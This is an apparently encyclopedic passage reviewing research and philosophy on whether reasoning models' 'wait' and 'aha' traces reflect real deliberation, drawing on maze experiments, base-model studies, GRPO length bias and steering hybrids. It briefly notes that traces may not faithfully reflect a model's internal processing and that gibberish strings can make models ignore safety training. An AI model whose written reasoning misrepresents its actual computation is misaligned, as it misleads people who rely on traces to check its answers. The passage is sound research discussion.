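Kambhampati and colleagues object to calling the text "reasoning" or "thinking", and prefer the neutral term "intermediate tokens". They do not deny that this text improves accuracy or that it can have a readable meaning. They argue that it need not have one, and that any meaning it does have may be a coincidence that comes from the human writing in the training data. Their test is whether the answer follows logically from the question and the trace together.

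They single out the "aha moment". A person may say "aha" to mark a sudden change of mind, but they argue that a model has no such internal state, and that each forward pass differs from the last only by one added token. They are right about how one pass leads to the next, but an "aha" could still express something internal, because the network's activations could already reflect a failed check earlier in the text. A probe can help test whether they do.

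Their main evidence comes from small models trained to solve mazes. The group chose this task because a program can check every line of the working, whereas R1's long traces are difficult to check for logical errors. Each training example contained a maze, the working of a standard path-finding algorithm called A\*, and the resulting path. The trained models produced both valid working with wrong paths and invalid working with right paths. The group reports only a loose correlation between valid working and correct paths, especially on mazes unlike those in training.

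They then trained models on working taken from other mazes. Models trained only on this swapped working found correct paths about as well as models trained only on correct working, while models trained on a mixture did worse. Kambhampati and colleagues infer that the models benefit from a consistent pattern, regardless of its meaning. Their last experiment is the most relevant to outcome-based reinforcement learning. Training with GRPO, the method DeepSeek used, made the models' paths more accurate but did not necessarily make their working more valid. Even models that had learned from swapped working found correct paths more often after this training, but their working remained almost entirely invalid.

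The group found a similar result in question answering. Llama and Qwen models fine-tuned on correct answers with incorrect working did better than those fine-tuned on correct answers with correct working. In a separate study, R1's long, meandering traces were the most useful for training smaller models, but human participants found them the least comprehensible.

These experiments show that readable, valid reasoning is not necessary for accuracy, but they are weaker evidence about R1-Zero. Their models learned to write nonsense from examples that researchers gave them, whereas R1-Zero had no examples to copy during its reinforcement learning. Reward did not correct the bad reasoning, which is informative, but rewarding final answers puts little pressure on a model to change reasoning that already leads to correct ones. Kambhampati and colleagues also cite the accuracy that DeepSeek lost in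 making R1's traces readable, though the finished R1 had recovered that loss on AIME.

Their case against treating length as a sign of effort is stronger. A model trained on complex mazes often wrote extremely long working for an open space with no walls, where A\* would have needed hardly any steps. They also argue that spreading the final reward evenly over all the tokens gives models an incentive to write more. That does not follow from the even spread alone, because writing more does not raise the average reward unless longer responses are right more often.

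As an alternative, they suggest that a model learns to extend its own prompt. For a task $T$ there may be some added text $PA$, a "prompt augmentation", such that

$$P\big(\mathrm{Sol}(\mathrm{LLM}(T + PA),\, T)\big) \;>\; P\big(\mathrm{Sol}(\mathrm{LLM}(T),\, T)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{LLM}(x)$ is the model's output for input $x$ and $\mathrm{Sol}(y, T)$ means that $y$ solves $T$. The added text makes a correct answer more likely, and nothing in the inequality requires a person to understand it. Strings of gibberish that get models to ignore their safety training show that unreadable text can have strong effects. Kambhampati and colleagues call the idea speculative.

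If they are right, much of the text would fall outside this reference's definition of a learned performance, because it would help the model reach the answer. Writing "wait" could improve the odds of a correct answer even if the model had not detected an error. Readers would still be wrong to take the apparent check at face value, which is the paper's practical concern. The group found that showing people a model's trace, or a summary of it, made them more likely to accept wrong answers.

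### What researchers told Quanta

The disagreement had not narrowed by July 2026, when Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* collected views from both sides. Kambhampati told the magazine that models perform "approximate retrieval", which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. He compared the traces to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, where the exact words hardly matter. He also thinks it implausible that a model would describe its reasoning step by step before giving a solution, because guessing the solution is easier. That argument is persuasive for loans but much less so for the chain task, where each step is easy and a guess between the two ends is right only half the time.

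Others shared some of his doubts without going as far as his theory. William Merrill of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago said that nothing guarantees a reasoning trace is meaningful. He had worked on a 2024 study in which strings of dots could effectively replace readable reasoning. Pavel Izmailov, who works at New York University and at Anthropic, thought reinforcement learning was unlikely to give models an incentive to write faithful traces. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute noted that reasoning models are more accurate, but said that their text may not reflect what goes on inside them and that researchers can delete much of it.

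Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagreed. He called the previous summer's critical papers "scientific" in "big, big air quotes", and attributed a well-known negative result from Apple to a flaw in now obsolete models. He pointed to the unit distance problem, an open question in mathematics that an OpenAI model had solved in May 2026, and said that "the model is reasoning like a human would". He said anyone could check this because OpenAI had released the chain of thought. But OpenAI had released a summary that two human experts rewrote with the help of another model, so it is poor evidence of how the original text read.

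The proof itself is better evidence. It is hard to believe that a model computed a new mathematical result in one forward pass and then wrote pages of unnecessary text, so Bubeck's example counts against the idea that most of a long trace does not contribute to the answer. It is weaker evidence against Kambhampati, who accepts that the text helps and disputes only why. Every researcher who spoke to Quanta accepted that failures in small open models might not carry over to the newest commercial ones. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw traces.

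## The view that there is no author for the reasoning to belong to

Anyone who calls a check the model's own deliberation assumes that something is deliberating, and even the word "performance" suggests a performer. Some philosophers and computer scientists reject that assumption. They hold that a language model is not an agent, or not even a thinker, so when it writes "wait", no one is reconsidering or pretending to reconsider.

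### Sampling and choosing

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Joseph Keshet (2026) argues that nobody should hold a language model morally responsible for its output. He holds that responsibility requires an agent that can take an action as its own and then defend it or take it back. Such an agent needs states that mean something to the agent itself. A person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken, but a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is only faulty, because its reading is about temperature only for the people who use it. Keshet argues that language models are like the thermometer in this respect.

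Keshet then considers the random draw that picks each token. The draw does not evaluate alternatives, though it may look like a choice because the same prompt can produce one response with a "wait" and one without. He writes that "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". He extends the argument to reasoning models, which he says may produce several explanations and select the most frequent one without understanding them as competing reasons or endorsing one as their own conclusion.

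He is right about the draw, but it supports neither side. If a developer switched off the randomness, so that the model always wrote its most probable token, a "wait" that still appeared would be no more or less a decision than before. Whether it is a decision depends on whether the probabilities respond to reasons. Keshet's example doesn't settle that, because it concerns a choice among several finished candidates, whereas a revision happens inside a single trace.

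His description of training also fits R1-Zero badly. He writes that models learn to predict human text from correct preceding tokens, and that sampling plays no part in training. This is true of base models, but outcome-based reinforcement learning trains the model on its own samples, in which each token depends on the model's earlier text, mistakes included. This weakens the support for his conclusion, because "statistical regularities in language use" no longer describes everything the training rewarded. It doesn't refute the conclusion, since a reward for correct answers does not obviously give a network states that mean something to it.

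Keshet answers two philosophical objections that bear on reasoning traces. One comes from functionalists, who hold that a state counts as a belief or an intention because of its causal role, whatever it is made of. He replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs does not show that a system's states mean anything to it. Few functionalists would claim that it does, since their theory is about the causal organization between inputs and outputs. His reply leaves open whether a network could have the right organization.

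Compatibilists hold that free action can have causes, as long as the causes work through a mechanism that responds to reasons. Keshet accepts this standard and argues that models fail it because statistical correlations govern their behaviour. But a mechanism built from correlations might still respond to reasons, and researchers can test for this by changing the result of a check and seeing whether the rest of the trace changes. Keshet's argument is stronger on his other requirement, that an agent regard its actions as its own. The "I" in R1's traces is poor evidence that the model does this, since DeepSeek chose the first-person style for its users.

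### Thinking without deliberating

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, argue that ChatGPT lacks thought, which is more basic than agency. They claim that thinkers are by nature rational, and that if ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational, because it does not respond correctly to its evidence. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, set out the reasoning behind the claim about evidence. A rational subject's beliefs mostly support the conclusions it draws from them. But any beliefs a language model started from would be about patterns of words, and nothing about a city follows from how often "Paris" comes after "the capital of France is".

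This is less persuasive for algebra. When −2 is substituted into an equation in a trace and the two sides differ, it is hard to say whether the work is about numbers or only numerals. People also do long division by following rules for moving numerals around.

Gottlieb and colleagues argue against the other premise, that thinkers must be rational. They point out that a teacher who finds a bad inference in a student's homework does not conclude that the student made no inference, and that someone who sees a straight stick as bent still sees the stick. They conclude that a system that always reasoned badly would still be thinking. Stoljar and Zhang prefer to say that a creature that never responds correctly to its evidence is not a thinker, but Gottlieb and colleagues see no good reason to agree.

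Their own proposal is that models, if they think at all, think only by association, as when the word "unscrupulous" makes someone think of lawyers. They test for association by asking what can break the link. A person who vomits after eating lutefisk may feel sick at the smell for years, and learning that someone had poisoned the fish does not help. Extinction does help, where the person repeatedly smells the fish without getting sick, and so does counterconditioning, where the smell takes on a good value instead of a bad one.

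They then go through the ways of changing a language model.

- **More text prediction** works like extinction. A model that has seen only the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will stop following "sleep" with "furiously" after enough training on Wikipedia.
- **Training on human ratings** works like counterconditioning. Low scores discourage a reply such as "that's a stupid question".
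- **Changing the sampling settings** doesn't act on any particular link, much as an electrode in the brain could disrupt reasoning and association alike.
- **Chatting** is the difficult case, because a user can type what look like reasons. Gottlieb and colleagues reply that the model's weights, its learned parameters, do not change during a chat. They locate a model's beliefs in its weights, so nothing the user types becomes a belief, and a consideration that the model does not believe cannot be its reason for anything.

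They discuss ratings by people, but the argument also applies to reward on final answers. A wrong answer makes the steps that led to it less likely, without giving the model any reason against them. On this account, a model that has just squared an equation might move on to "wait, let me substitute the roots back in" because the two are associated, as "unscrupulous" is with "lawyer". That would be thinking, since people count such jumps as thinking in their own case, but it would not be deliberation in Arpaly and Schroeder's sense, which requires a mental action. It could still meet this reference's looser definition, since an associative check can change the answer, respond to something the model registers, and persist because it helps.

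The argument about chatting is the most doubtful part. In the earlier worked trace, the model drops its answer of 0 after −2 fails the substitution. Because the weights don't change, Gottlieb and colleagues would have to deny that the failure was the model's reason for dropping it. But a person who could not form lasting memories might do the same substitution on paper and drop the answer, and nobody would deny that the failed check was that person's reason. Gottlieb and colleagues also grant that a model's ability to pick up a new pattern from its prompt doesn't look much like associative learning. Their case is stronger for how training shapes a model than for what happens within a trace.

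### Three candidates

Even if a reasoning trace involves thinking of some kind, it may be unclear whose thinking it is. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, call this the individuation problem, the question of which of a language model's processes and outputs belong to the same mind. For a reasoning trace, the main candidates are the trained network, the character it voices, and the single run that produced the trace.

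"The model" usually means the network. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that we talk instead to a "quasi-agent" tied to the memory of one conversation. Beckmann and Butlin list his objections to the idea that we talk to the network. The network is an abstract function that need not run anywhere, it does not change during a conversation, and it behaves too differently across contexts to have one coherent character. The hardware is not a better candidate, because one conversation can move between data centres while one chip serves many conversations.

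*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues for treating the speaker as a character. A developer gives a base model some text that introduces a helpful assistant, and the model continues with what such an assistant would plausibly say. The paper compares the model to a performer in improvised theatre. The characters can appear to have beliefs and goals, but the network and its sampling procedure have none, so there is no agent behind the role-play.

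They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that agrees to think of an object gives answers that fit its earlier ones without having picked an object. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different one. An "aha" could be similar, in that another sample from the same point in the trace might go straight to the answer with no discovery.

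R1-Zero's training began this way, with a base model and a template about an assistant who thinks before answering. But Shanahan and colleagues restrict their account to base models and write that reinforcement learning may blur the line between the network and its characters. They note in a footnote that a chatbot could avoid the problem in the game by recording its object in a hidden monologue. A reasoning trace similarly records intermediate results, so once it contains the failure at −2, that result is available to every later step.

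Even if the model is role-playing, the character it plays could be the author of the reasoning. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that a character has a mind if attributing psychological states to it predicts its behaviour accurately, robustly and without too much work. On this view, the network only simulates the character, and the author of a "wait" would be the assistant in the trace, provided the trace contains only one character. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, compared R1 with the chat model DeepSeek-V3 on 8,262 problems. R1's traces contained more self-posed questions and answers and more shifts of perspective, even after controlling for length. In one trace, written while rewording a sentence, an objection that one proposal adds an idea is followed by "Wait, that's not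 a word." Kim and colleagues interpret such passages as a debate between simulated voices. The evidence for several voices is thin, though, because another language model identified them and a person editing alone might write the same lines.

The remaining candidate is the run, the network as it works through one conversation, whatever hardware it uses. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step to the next, and that this is too little for a lasting speaker. Beckmann and Butlin defend the run, replying that each step also draws on internal representations from earlier steps. In Llama 3 70B, an open model, the prediction at the 101st token uses 64,000 links to these representations.

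Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) point out in *State over Tokens* that the network could recompute all of those stored representations exactly from the tokens alone, which weakens this reply. The links therefore carry no information beyond what the transcript and the weights already determine. This matters if a persisting mind needs memory beyond its written record, but it matters much less for explaining a revision, since the later steps do use what the earlier ones computed.

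### One "wait", three verdicts

In the earlier worked trace, the model first answers 0, the sum of the four roots. After writing "wait", it rules out −2 and two other roots, which leaves only $x = 1$, so its final answer is 1.

If the author is the network, nobody changed their mind, because the weights were the same throughout. They gave some probability to both the "wait" and an immediate answer of 0. The reward also shaped the network, so the charge that the phrase is a learned habit applies to it. But a habit is not an act of deliberation, and on this reading the trace is one sample of what the network tends to write.

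If the author is the character, the assistant made a slip and caught it, in the same sense that Hamlet hesitates. This would be true even if the network had computed the answer 1 before writing the substitution, because whether the character reconsiders depends only on what the text depicts.

If the author is the run, the text alone doesn't show whether it reconsidered. It did if it had really settled on 0 and the failure at −2 changed its final answer, but the "wait" was only a performance if it would have answered 1 anyway.

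Someone who denies that there is an author can point out that no candidate has everything we would expect of a human author. The network has the training history, the character is who "I" refers to, and the run is where the reasoning changes course. But a run is the trained network in use, so training shapes it much as schooling shapes how a person solves a problem. The run is the best candidate for the author of revisions, and whether a revision counts as deliberation depends on what the check did only if we treat the run as the author.

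### Whether people would pass

If Keshet's conditions applied to every step, they would exclude much human thinking. For example, someone adding up a restaurant bill who mutters "no, that's wrong" and starts again may not have weighed any reasons, and probably did not endorse the decision to start over. Gottlieb and colleagues describe a theory in which basic inferences need not be conscious or reflective, and only a richer kind involves a disposition to endorse the step.

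Keshet can answer that he requires only the capacity to explain the recount afterwards and accept it as one's own, which the diner has. The diner's recount then still counts as the diner's own, but two identical checks can differ in status because of abilities that neither check used. That is sensible for blame, which is Keshet's subject, but it does little to settle whether a particular recount was a response to a mistake.

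People can meet Stoljar and Zhang's condition more easily, because Stoljar and Zhang intend it to hold only by and large and allow for the well-known human biases. The associative account excludes no one, since it counts unreflective jumps as thinking.

### Causal use without an author

A written step is causally used if changing or removing it would change the answer. This definition mentions no author, and Levy and colleagues provide a way to think about it without one. They treat the tokens of a trace as the state of a computation, the record that one step leaves for the next. If $S_k$ is the text so far and $\mathcal{M}$ is the network with its sampling, then

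$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k),$$

where $\oplus$ means adding the new token to the end.

They illustrate the idea with a simple function that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each new number is computed from all the earlier ones. One version of the function adds 10 to every number it writes, so it writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. It subtracts the 10 before each calculation and before reporting the answer, 42. If someone changes the 15 to 16 as soon as it is written, the function calculates with 6 instead of 5 and reports 48. The written number has a causal effect on the answer, although the function is not an author and the number does not mean what it appears to mean.

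Levy and colleagues claim that a change in the state leads to a different process. If they mean that the answer must change too, they go too far, because a model may reach the same result by another route. Models could also write many decorative steps, whose removal makes almost no difference. Levy and colleagues also warn that "I need to reconsider this approach" might encode something unrelated to reconsidering, as the 15 encodes a 5. So even if deleting the phrase changed the answer, that would not be enough to show that the phrase marks a check. Researchers would also have to find out whether the phrase tends to appear where the network's internal state indicates a problem, which they can do without deciding whether the reasoning has an author.

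## Whether reward created the habit of revising or selected it from human text

The three views of reasoning traces explain the habit of revising differently. DeepSeek's term "self-evolution" suggests that the model discovered during training that checking its work helps. On the view that the reasoning is a performance, reward selected phrases like "wait" because they appeared alongside right answers. Those who deny that the reasoning has an author can point to the human writing in the training data, where people often break off and start again.

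These accounts are easier to test if we separate a habit's first appearance from how often and where in a trace it occurs. A model could have learned from web pages how to write "wait, that can't be right" and learned from reward when to write it.

### Revising before any reward

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, looked for revisions in DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model that DeepSeek turned into R1-Zero. Earlier studies had found reflective words in the smaller base models that other groups used to imitate R1-Zero, but had not tested DeepSeek-V3-Base. Liu and colleagues gave it 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, using R1-Zero's template.

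The model had never received a reward, yet it wrote "Aha!" and "wait" and proposed verifying the problem conditions again. Answering a question about Pascal's triangle, it began a calculation, wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again", and then gave a correct formula for the number of entries in the first $n$ rows. People write stage directions between asterisks in chats and on forums, so this revision almost certainly comes from such text.

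The study counted revisions more carefully than DeepSeek or Kuaishou did. It left "wait" and "try again" out of its keyword list because they produced too many false alarms. It also used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge each response, because even a phrase like "check again" doesn't always signal a revision. In one response, it only meant trying the next value of $k$.

This is good evidence of when reflection first appeared, but poor evidence of how often it occurred. A question counted as showing reflection if at least one of eight responses contained it, so even a rare habit could produce a sizeable count. Liu and colleagues write that the base model produces "a decent amount" of self-reflection and that R1-Zero reflects more often, but they don't quantify the increase in their text. R1-Zero's correct responses were also about eight times as long as the base model's (roughly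 4,970 characters against 620), which left more room for remarks of every kind.

Reflection did not imply higher accuracy. Liu and colleagues took the questions on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight attempts, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the responses that contained reflection with those that did not. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate. Holding the question fixed strengthens the comparison, but the model has more occasion to reflect when a response has already gone wrong. Liu and colleagues add that reflection may have helped during training by making the model explore more.

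"Human text" may not be quite accurate, since the pages DeepSeek trained on included answers from OpenAI's models. Better evidence comes from the OLMo-2 models, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout pretraining. Researchers at Essential AI tested 40 of these checkpoints in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025). They took worked solutions, planted small errors that led to wrong answers, added "Wait," at the end, and let the model continue. An early checkpoint of a small model continued with "we forgot the cow! So the answer is 8."

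Across six sets of tasks, the models recovered from a planted error at least once in 231 of the 240 combinations of task and checkpoint, and recoveries became more common with more pretraining. They recovered from their own mistakes at least once in 154 of 240. A single recovery is weak evidence, and the researchers counted every correct answer as reflection, even when the model never mentioned the error. However, explicit corrections also became more common with more pretraining. The researchers were surprised to see this much explicit reflection in models that had learned from ordinary web data.

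### Sudden or gradual

DeepSeek reports that "wait" was nearly absent from R1-Zero's early responses and spiked after step 8,000. This is compatible with the base model's occasional "wait", since a phrase can be too rare to notice and then become common. But it doesn't settle whether the model acquired the habit of revising suddenly, as some researchers understand the "aha moment".

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, looked for such a jump in a model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on fewer than 5,000 puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The reward depended on the answer and the format of the response. Responses grew from about 500 tokens to about 2,000 over the first thousand steps, and words such as "check" and "verify" became steadily more frequent over the 1,800 steps the researchers tracked. They saw no sudden jump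 in the frequency of any of these words and concluded that training probably has no distinct "aha moment".

The model was already reflecting, exploring alternatives and verifying by step 10. Ten updates at a very low learning rate can hardly teach a new skill, so the model probably had these behaviours before reward training began. It started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model that had already had training beyond text prediction. Xie and colleagues write that the behaviours emerged through training and were absent from the puzzles, but the model could have learned them earlier from other text. The researchers also tried the corresponding base model and found nearly identical curves for accuracy, reward and length, though these curves are little evidence about individual words.

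The models' wording supports this. The trained model often wrote "re-evaluate" and almost never "reevaluate", which Xie and colleagues tentatively attribute to its pretraining data. Liu and colleagues found that "re-evaluate" was one of the most frequent reflective words in responses from the Qwen2.5 base models and never appeared in those from DeepSeek's base models, while Llama models favoured "think again". A reward for correct answers does not distinguish between these phrases, so the choice of words must come mostly from earlier text.

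Logic-RL does not refute DeepSeek's observation, since the two models differ greatly in size and their training steps are not comparable.

*Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* (2025) reports how often models that answer questions about images used expressions such as "re-evaluate" and "re-check" before and after reinforcement learning. The researchers compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B with two models that other groups had trained from it using GRPO, sampling 16 responses to each problem in MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures. The paper gives the frequencies without a unit, but they are probably percentages of responses.

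| Model | Frequency of "aha"-like expressions | Accuracy when they appear | Overall accuracy on MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before GRPO | 6.07 | 20.17 | 24.87 |
| VLAA-Thinker | 6.59 | 18.98 | 26.61 |
| MM-Eureka | 11.98 | 18.68 | 28.36 |

VLAA-Thinker and MM-Eureka are separate models, so the rows do not show one model at three stages. The reflective expressions existed before GRPO, and in MM-Eureka they became about twice as common. Accuracy rose overall but not in the responses that contained these expressions. The researchers suggest that the "aha moment" may be "more of a mirage" than a sign of reasoning ability. The figures fit that reading but do not establish it. A model may write "re-evaluate" mostly on problems it finds hard, and those responses would then score below average even if every check helped.

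### Longer text without better reasoning

Revising could also become more frequent because of a flaw in the training rule. The version of GRPO that Liu and colleagues analyse divides the update for each response by the response's length. Suppose two wrong responses, one of 1,000 tokens and one of 5,000, have the same negative advantage. Each token of the longer response gets only a fifth of the discouragement, so the model's wrong answers tend to get longer. For correct answers, the bias favours short ones.

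Liu and colleagues removed the division by length and the division by the standard deviation, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with and without the change. With the change, responses still got longer as the reward rose, but they no longer grew wildly. Wrong answers became much shorter, and accuracy did not fall.

This qualifies the earlier point that a phrase with no effect on the answer should gain nothing on average, because under the biased rule, text that merely lengthens wrong answers can become more common. It is unknown how much of R1-Zero's growth came from this, but a rising count of "wait" does not by itself show that the word was useful.

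### Selection among existing patterns

Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe how reward could improve a model without teaching it anything new. They gave the same problems to models before and after outcome-based reinforcement learning and sorted the responses into patterns. In a geometry problem, for example, one pattern is to verify after every inequality, and another is to verify once after working through them all.

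They then estimated how often each pattern succeeds by taking the opening of a response that followed it, having the model continue from there, and checking the answer. After training, the models used high-scoring patterns more and low-scoring ones less. In a task where the model combines numbers to reach a target, it shifted away from a weak pattern and mostly towards the best one, while each pattern's success rate hardly changed.

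The paper's theory assumes that these success rates stay fixed. If $\pi_0(r)$ is the starting probability of pattern $r$, $p(r)$ is its success rate, and $\beta$ is the strength of a penalty for drifting from the starting model, then the best policy is

$$\pi(r) \;=\; \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(r)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{p(r)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. As an invented example, suppose a model has two ways of handling equations with square roots. It can solve and answer, which gives the right answer 40% of the time, or it can solve and then substitute the result back, which gives the right answer 70% of the time. It starts by substituting back in only a fifth of its responses. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula multiplies the odds of substituting back by $e^{3}$, or about 20.

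| Pattern | Right when used | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve and answer | 40% | 80% | 17% |
| Solve, then substitute back | 70% | 20% | 83% |

Overall accuracy rises from 46% to 65%, although the model is no better at either method. Selection alone cannot raise accuracy above 70%, the success rate of the better method, however small $\beta$ is.

The formula multiplies by the starting probability, so a pattern that starts at zero stays at zero. A language model never gives any text a probability of exactly zero, but a pattern that is never sampled cannot be rewarded. Chen and colleagues show that training can be extremely slow when the best pattern is rare at the start and a second-best one already beats the average, because reward then strengthens both.

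The evidence has limits, some of which the researchers acknowledge. Another language model defined most of the patterns, and real reasoning is messier than a choice from a short list. The body of the paper says success rates "sometimes" stay stable, which is weaker than the "mostly" in its abstract. The models had also received a short round of supervised fine-tuning, so their starting patterns were not purely those of a base model.

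Liu and colleagues' results for Llama-3.2-3B, a small base model, fit the account. Reinforcement learning with the corrected rule raised its average score on five mathematics benchmarks only from 3.3% to 6.8%. When they first gave the model more pretraining on mathematical text, the same reinforcement learning raised the score from 6.0% to 14.8%. With further pretraining on questions joined to their solutions, the score rose from 0.14% to 20.7%. Reinforcement learning thus improved scores more after additional pretraining on relevant text, even when the starting score was close to zero.

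### Knowing how and knowing when

Even if reward mostly selects the habit of revising from human text, it may still teach the model where to revise. Suppose a ten-line solution contains one mistake and the model rechecks one line. It finds the mistake 10% of the time if it chooses the line at random and every time if it always chooses the faulty line, though it checks equally often in both cases.

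Base models seem able to revise but rarely start doing so. Essential AI's models corrected more planted errors when the prompt ended with "Wait," than when it ended with the faulty reasoning alone, so they were partly lacking a cue to reconsider. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea in *From Emergence to Control* with Qwen2.5-1.5B, which reflected in only about 0.6% of cases. When they gave it a trained model's reasoning up to just before that model wrote "wait", it reflected in 18.6% of cases, compared with almost 100% for the trained model.

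Zhu and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign of a hidden capacity, but it is less clear that the base model recognised the right moment. The inserted reasoning was in the chatty style of a reasoning model, which alone may make "wait" a more likely next word. The trained model had also learned by copying R1's traces (distillation), so the gap between 18.6% and 100% measures the effect of imitation, not of reward on the model's own answers.

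In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested timing directly and kept the two kinds of training separate. They built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text and a trained model determines when to intervene.

1. They sorted the sentences in the trained model's traces into between 5 and 15 types, such as verifying a result or setting a subgoal, using the model's internal activations.
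2. For each type, they found a steering vector, a set of numbers that pushes the base model towards that type of sentence when added to its activations.
3. As the hybrid writes, both models predict the next token. Where they agree, the hybrid writes that token.
4. Where they disagree, the trained model's activations determine which type of sentence is due, and the matching vector steers the base model.

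The measure of success is the share of the accuracy gap between the base and trained models that the hybrid closes. These are some of the results on MATH500, a test set of 500 problems.

| Trained model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Trained | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | Reward | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | Reward | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
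| R1-Distill 8B | Copying R1 | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% |
| R1-Distill 32B | Copying R1 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ 32B | Copying, then reward | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Averaged over three benchmarks, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap for four models trained by reward and 11% for four distilled ones. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that training by reward mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while copying another model's traces teaches it new abilities.

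Their control experiments support the claim about timing. The full method closed about 77% of the gap for the 1.5B and 32B models on two benchmarks. When the researchers steered at random positions, the 1.5B hybrid did slightly worse than its base model, and the 32B hybrid closed only 28% of the gap. When they chose the type of sentence at random, the method closed 20% to 28%.

The paper's title still claims too much. The trained model reads the whole trace as the hybrid writes it, so its own processing of the problem guides every intervention. Venhoff and colleagues reply that they steer only 5% to 12% of tokens, with a handful of vectors, which is too little to dictate answers. But in a solution of 1,000 tokens, that is 50 to 120 well-placed interventions. They also fitted the vectors to predict the trained model's next words, so the vectors are not simply abilities found in the base model.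 And on MATH500, the hybrid closed only 50% to 60% of the gap between the base and trained models for the two larger models trained by reward. The rest of the gap comes from something other than timing, or from something this method can't capture.

The result for the distilled 8B model matches a puzzling earlier finding. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied the same model and its base, Llama-3.1-8B. They found a direction in the base model's activations that is stronger, on average, shortly before a backtracking sentence. Adding it to the distilled model's activations made that model backtrack much more, but adding it to the base model's had no effect. The direction did not simply raise the probability of the word "wait". Ward and colleagues infer that fine-tuning repurposed an existing representation. The direction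 is only one component of the mechanism, since it is often active where no backtracking follows.

In this distilled model, the link from internal state to revision seems to be new, although the state itself is old. Models trained only by reward seem to differ, at least up to a point. R1-Zero is one of them, but the released R1 was also trained to imitate prepared examples, so the finding about reward-only models may not apply to R1.

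### What the origin of a habit shows

According to the earlier argument from unspecified method, the deliberation is the model's own because nobody else supplied it. The base-model evidence undermines that step because human writers, and perhaps some chatbots, supplied the form of the check. Guo and colleagues' claim that R1-Zero explores patterns "independent of human priors" is hard to maintain for the same reason.

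But a habit learned from others can still be one's own. If a pupil learns from a teacher to substitute roots back into the original equation, and later finds a false root this way in an exam, the discovery is hers even though she did not invent the method. The working definition of authored deliberation also has no condition about who first wrote such a check. A teacher can explain that squaring may introduce false roots, whereas a training update only makes some text more probable. This difference may not matter much, since many pupils check their work because they once lost marks for not doing so.

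The evidence on origin also poses a problem for the idea of a learned performance, which holds that the text takes its form from past association with reward. The base model produced "Wait, I'm overthinking" before any training with reward. Reward can explain why such phrases became common and why useless ones persisted, but they resemble human thinking because the model learned them by imitating human text. That fits the view that the text has no author, at least for the base model, which was continuing the kind of text in which someone hesitates.

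The best case that reward added something is the timing of revisions, so it matters what triggers them. A model could learn to revise when its working has gone wrong, or after any line that looks like a final answer. Either rule could raise accuracy, and either could look like good timing in the hybrid experiment, which takes the trained model's choice of moments as given. Only a model following the first rule would be responding to the problem.

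## Whether revising makes the answers better

A model's own deliberation persists because it helps the model get things right, so if revising does not improve answers, the model's checks cannot count as deliberation of this kind. Liu and colleagues found that on nearly half of the questions they compared, R1-Zero's reflective responses were no more accurate than its other responses. The largest study of the issue, *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), examined more than a million traces and concluded that changes of mind seldom improve accuracy and are "symptoms of unstable inference behavior".

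### Counting changes of mind

They used GRPO, the method behind R1-Zero, to train three chat models: a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They trained the smallest model separately on cryptic crossword clues, mathematics (tested on MATH-500) and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a grid to free one car. Each of these runs lasted 1,000 steps. They trained the larger models on mathematics only, for 500 steps.

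The researchers saved a checkpoint of the model every 50 steps and had it attempt each test question eight times at each of four temperatures, which control how random the sampling is. The smallest model produced 723,200 traces, and the larger two produced 160,000 each.

Only the mathematics training was purely outcome-based, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer in the right format and 0 otherwise. The crossword reward included a term that grew with the length of the reasoning, and the Rush Hour reward gave partial credit. The prompts also encouraged revision, unlike R1-Zero's template. The mathematics prompt asked the model to repeat its steps if it spotted an error, and the crossword prompt supplied a sentence for starting again, "Wait, we need to reconsider."

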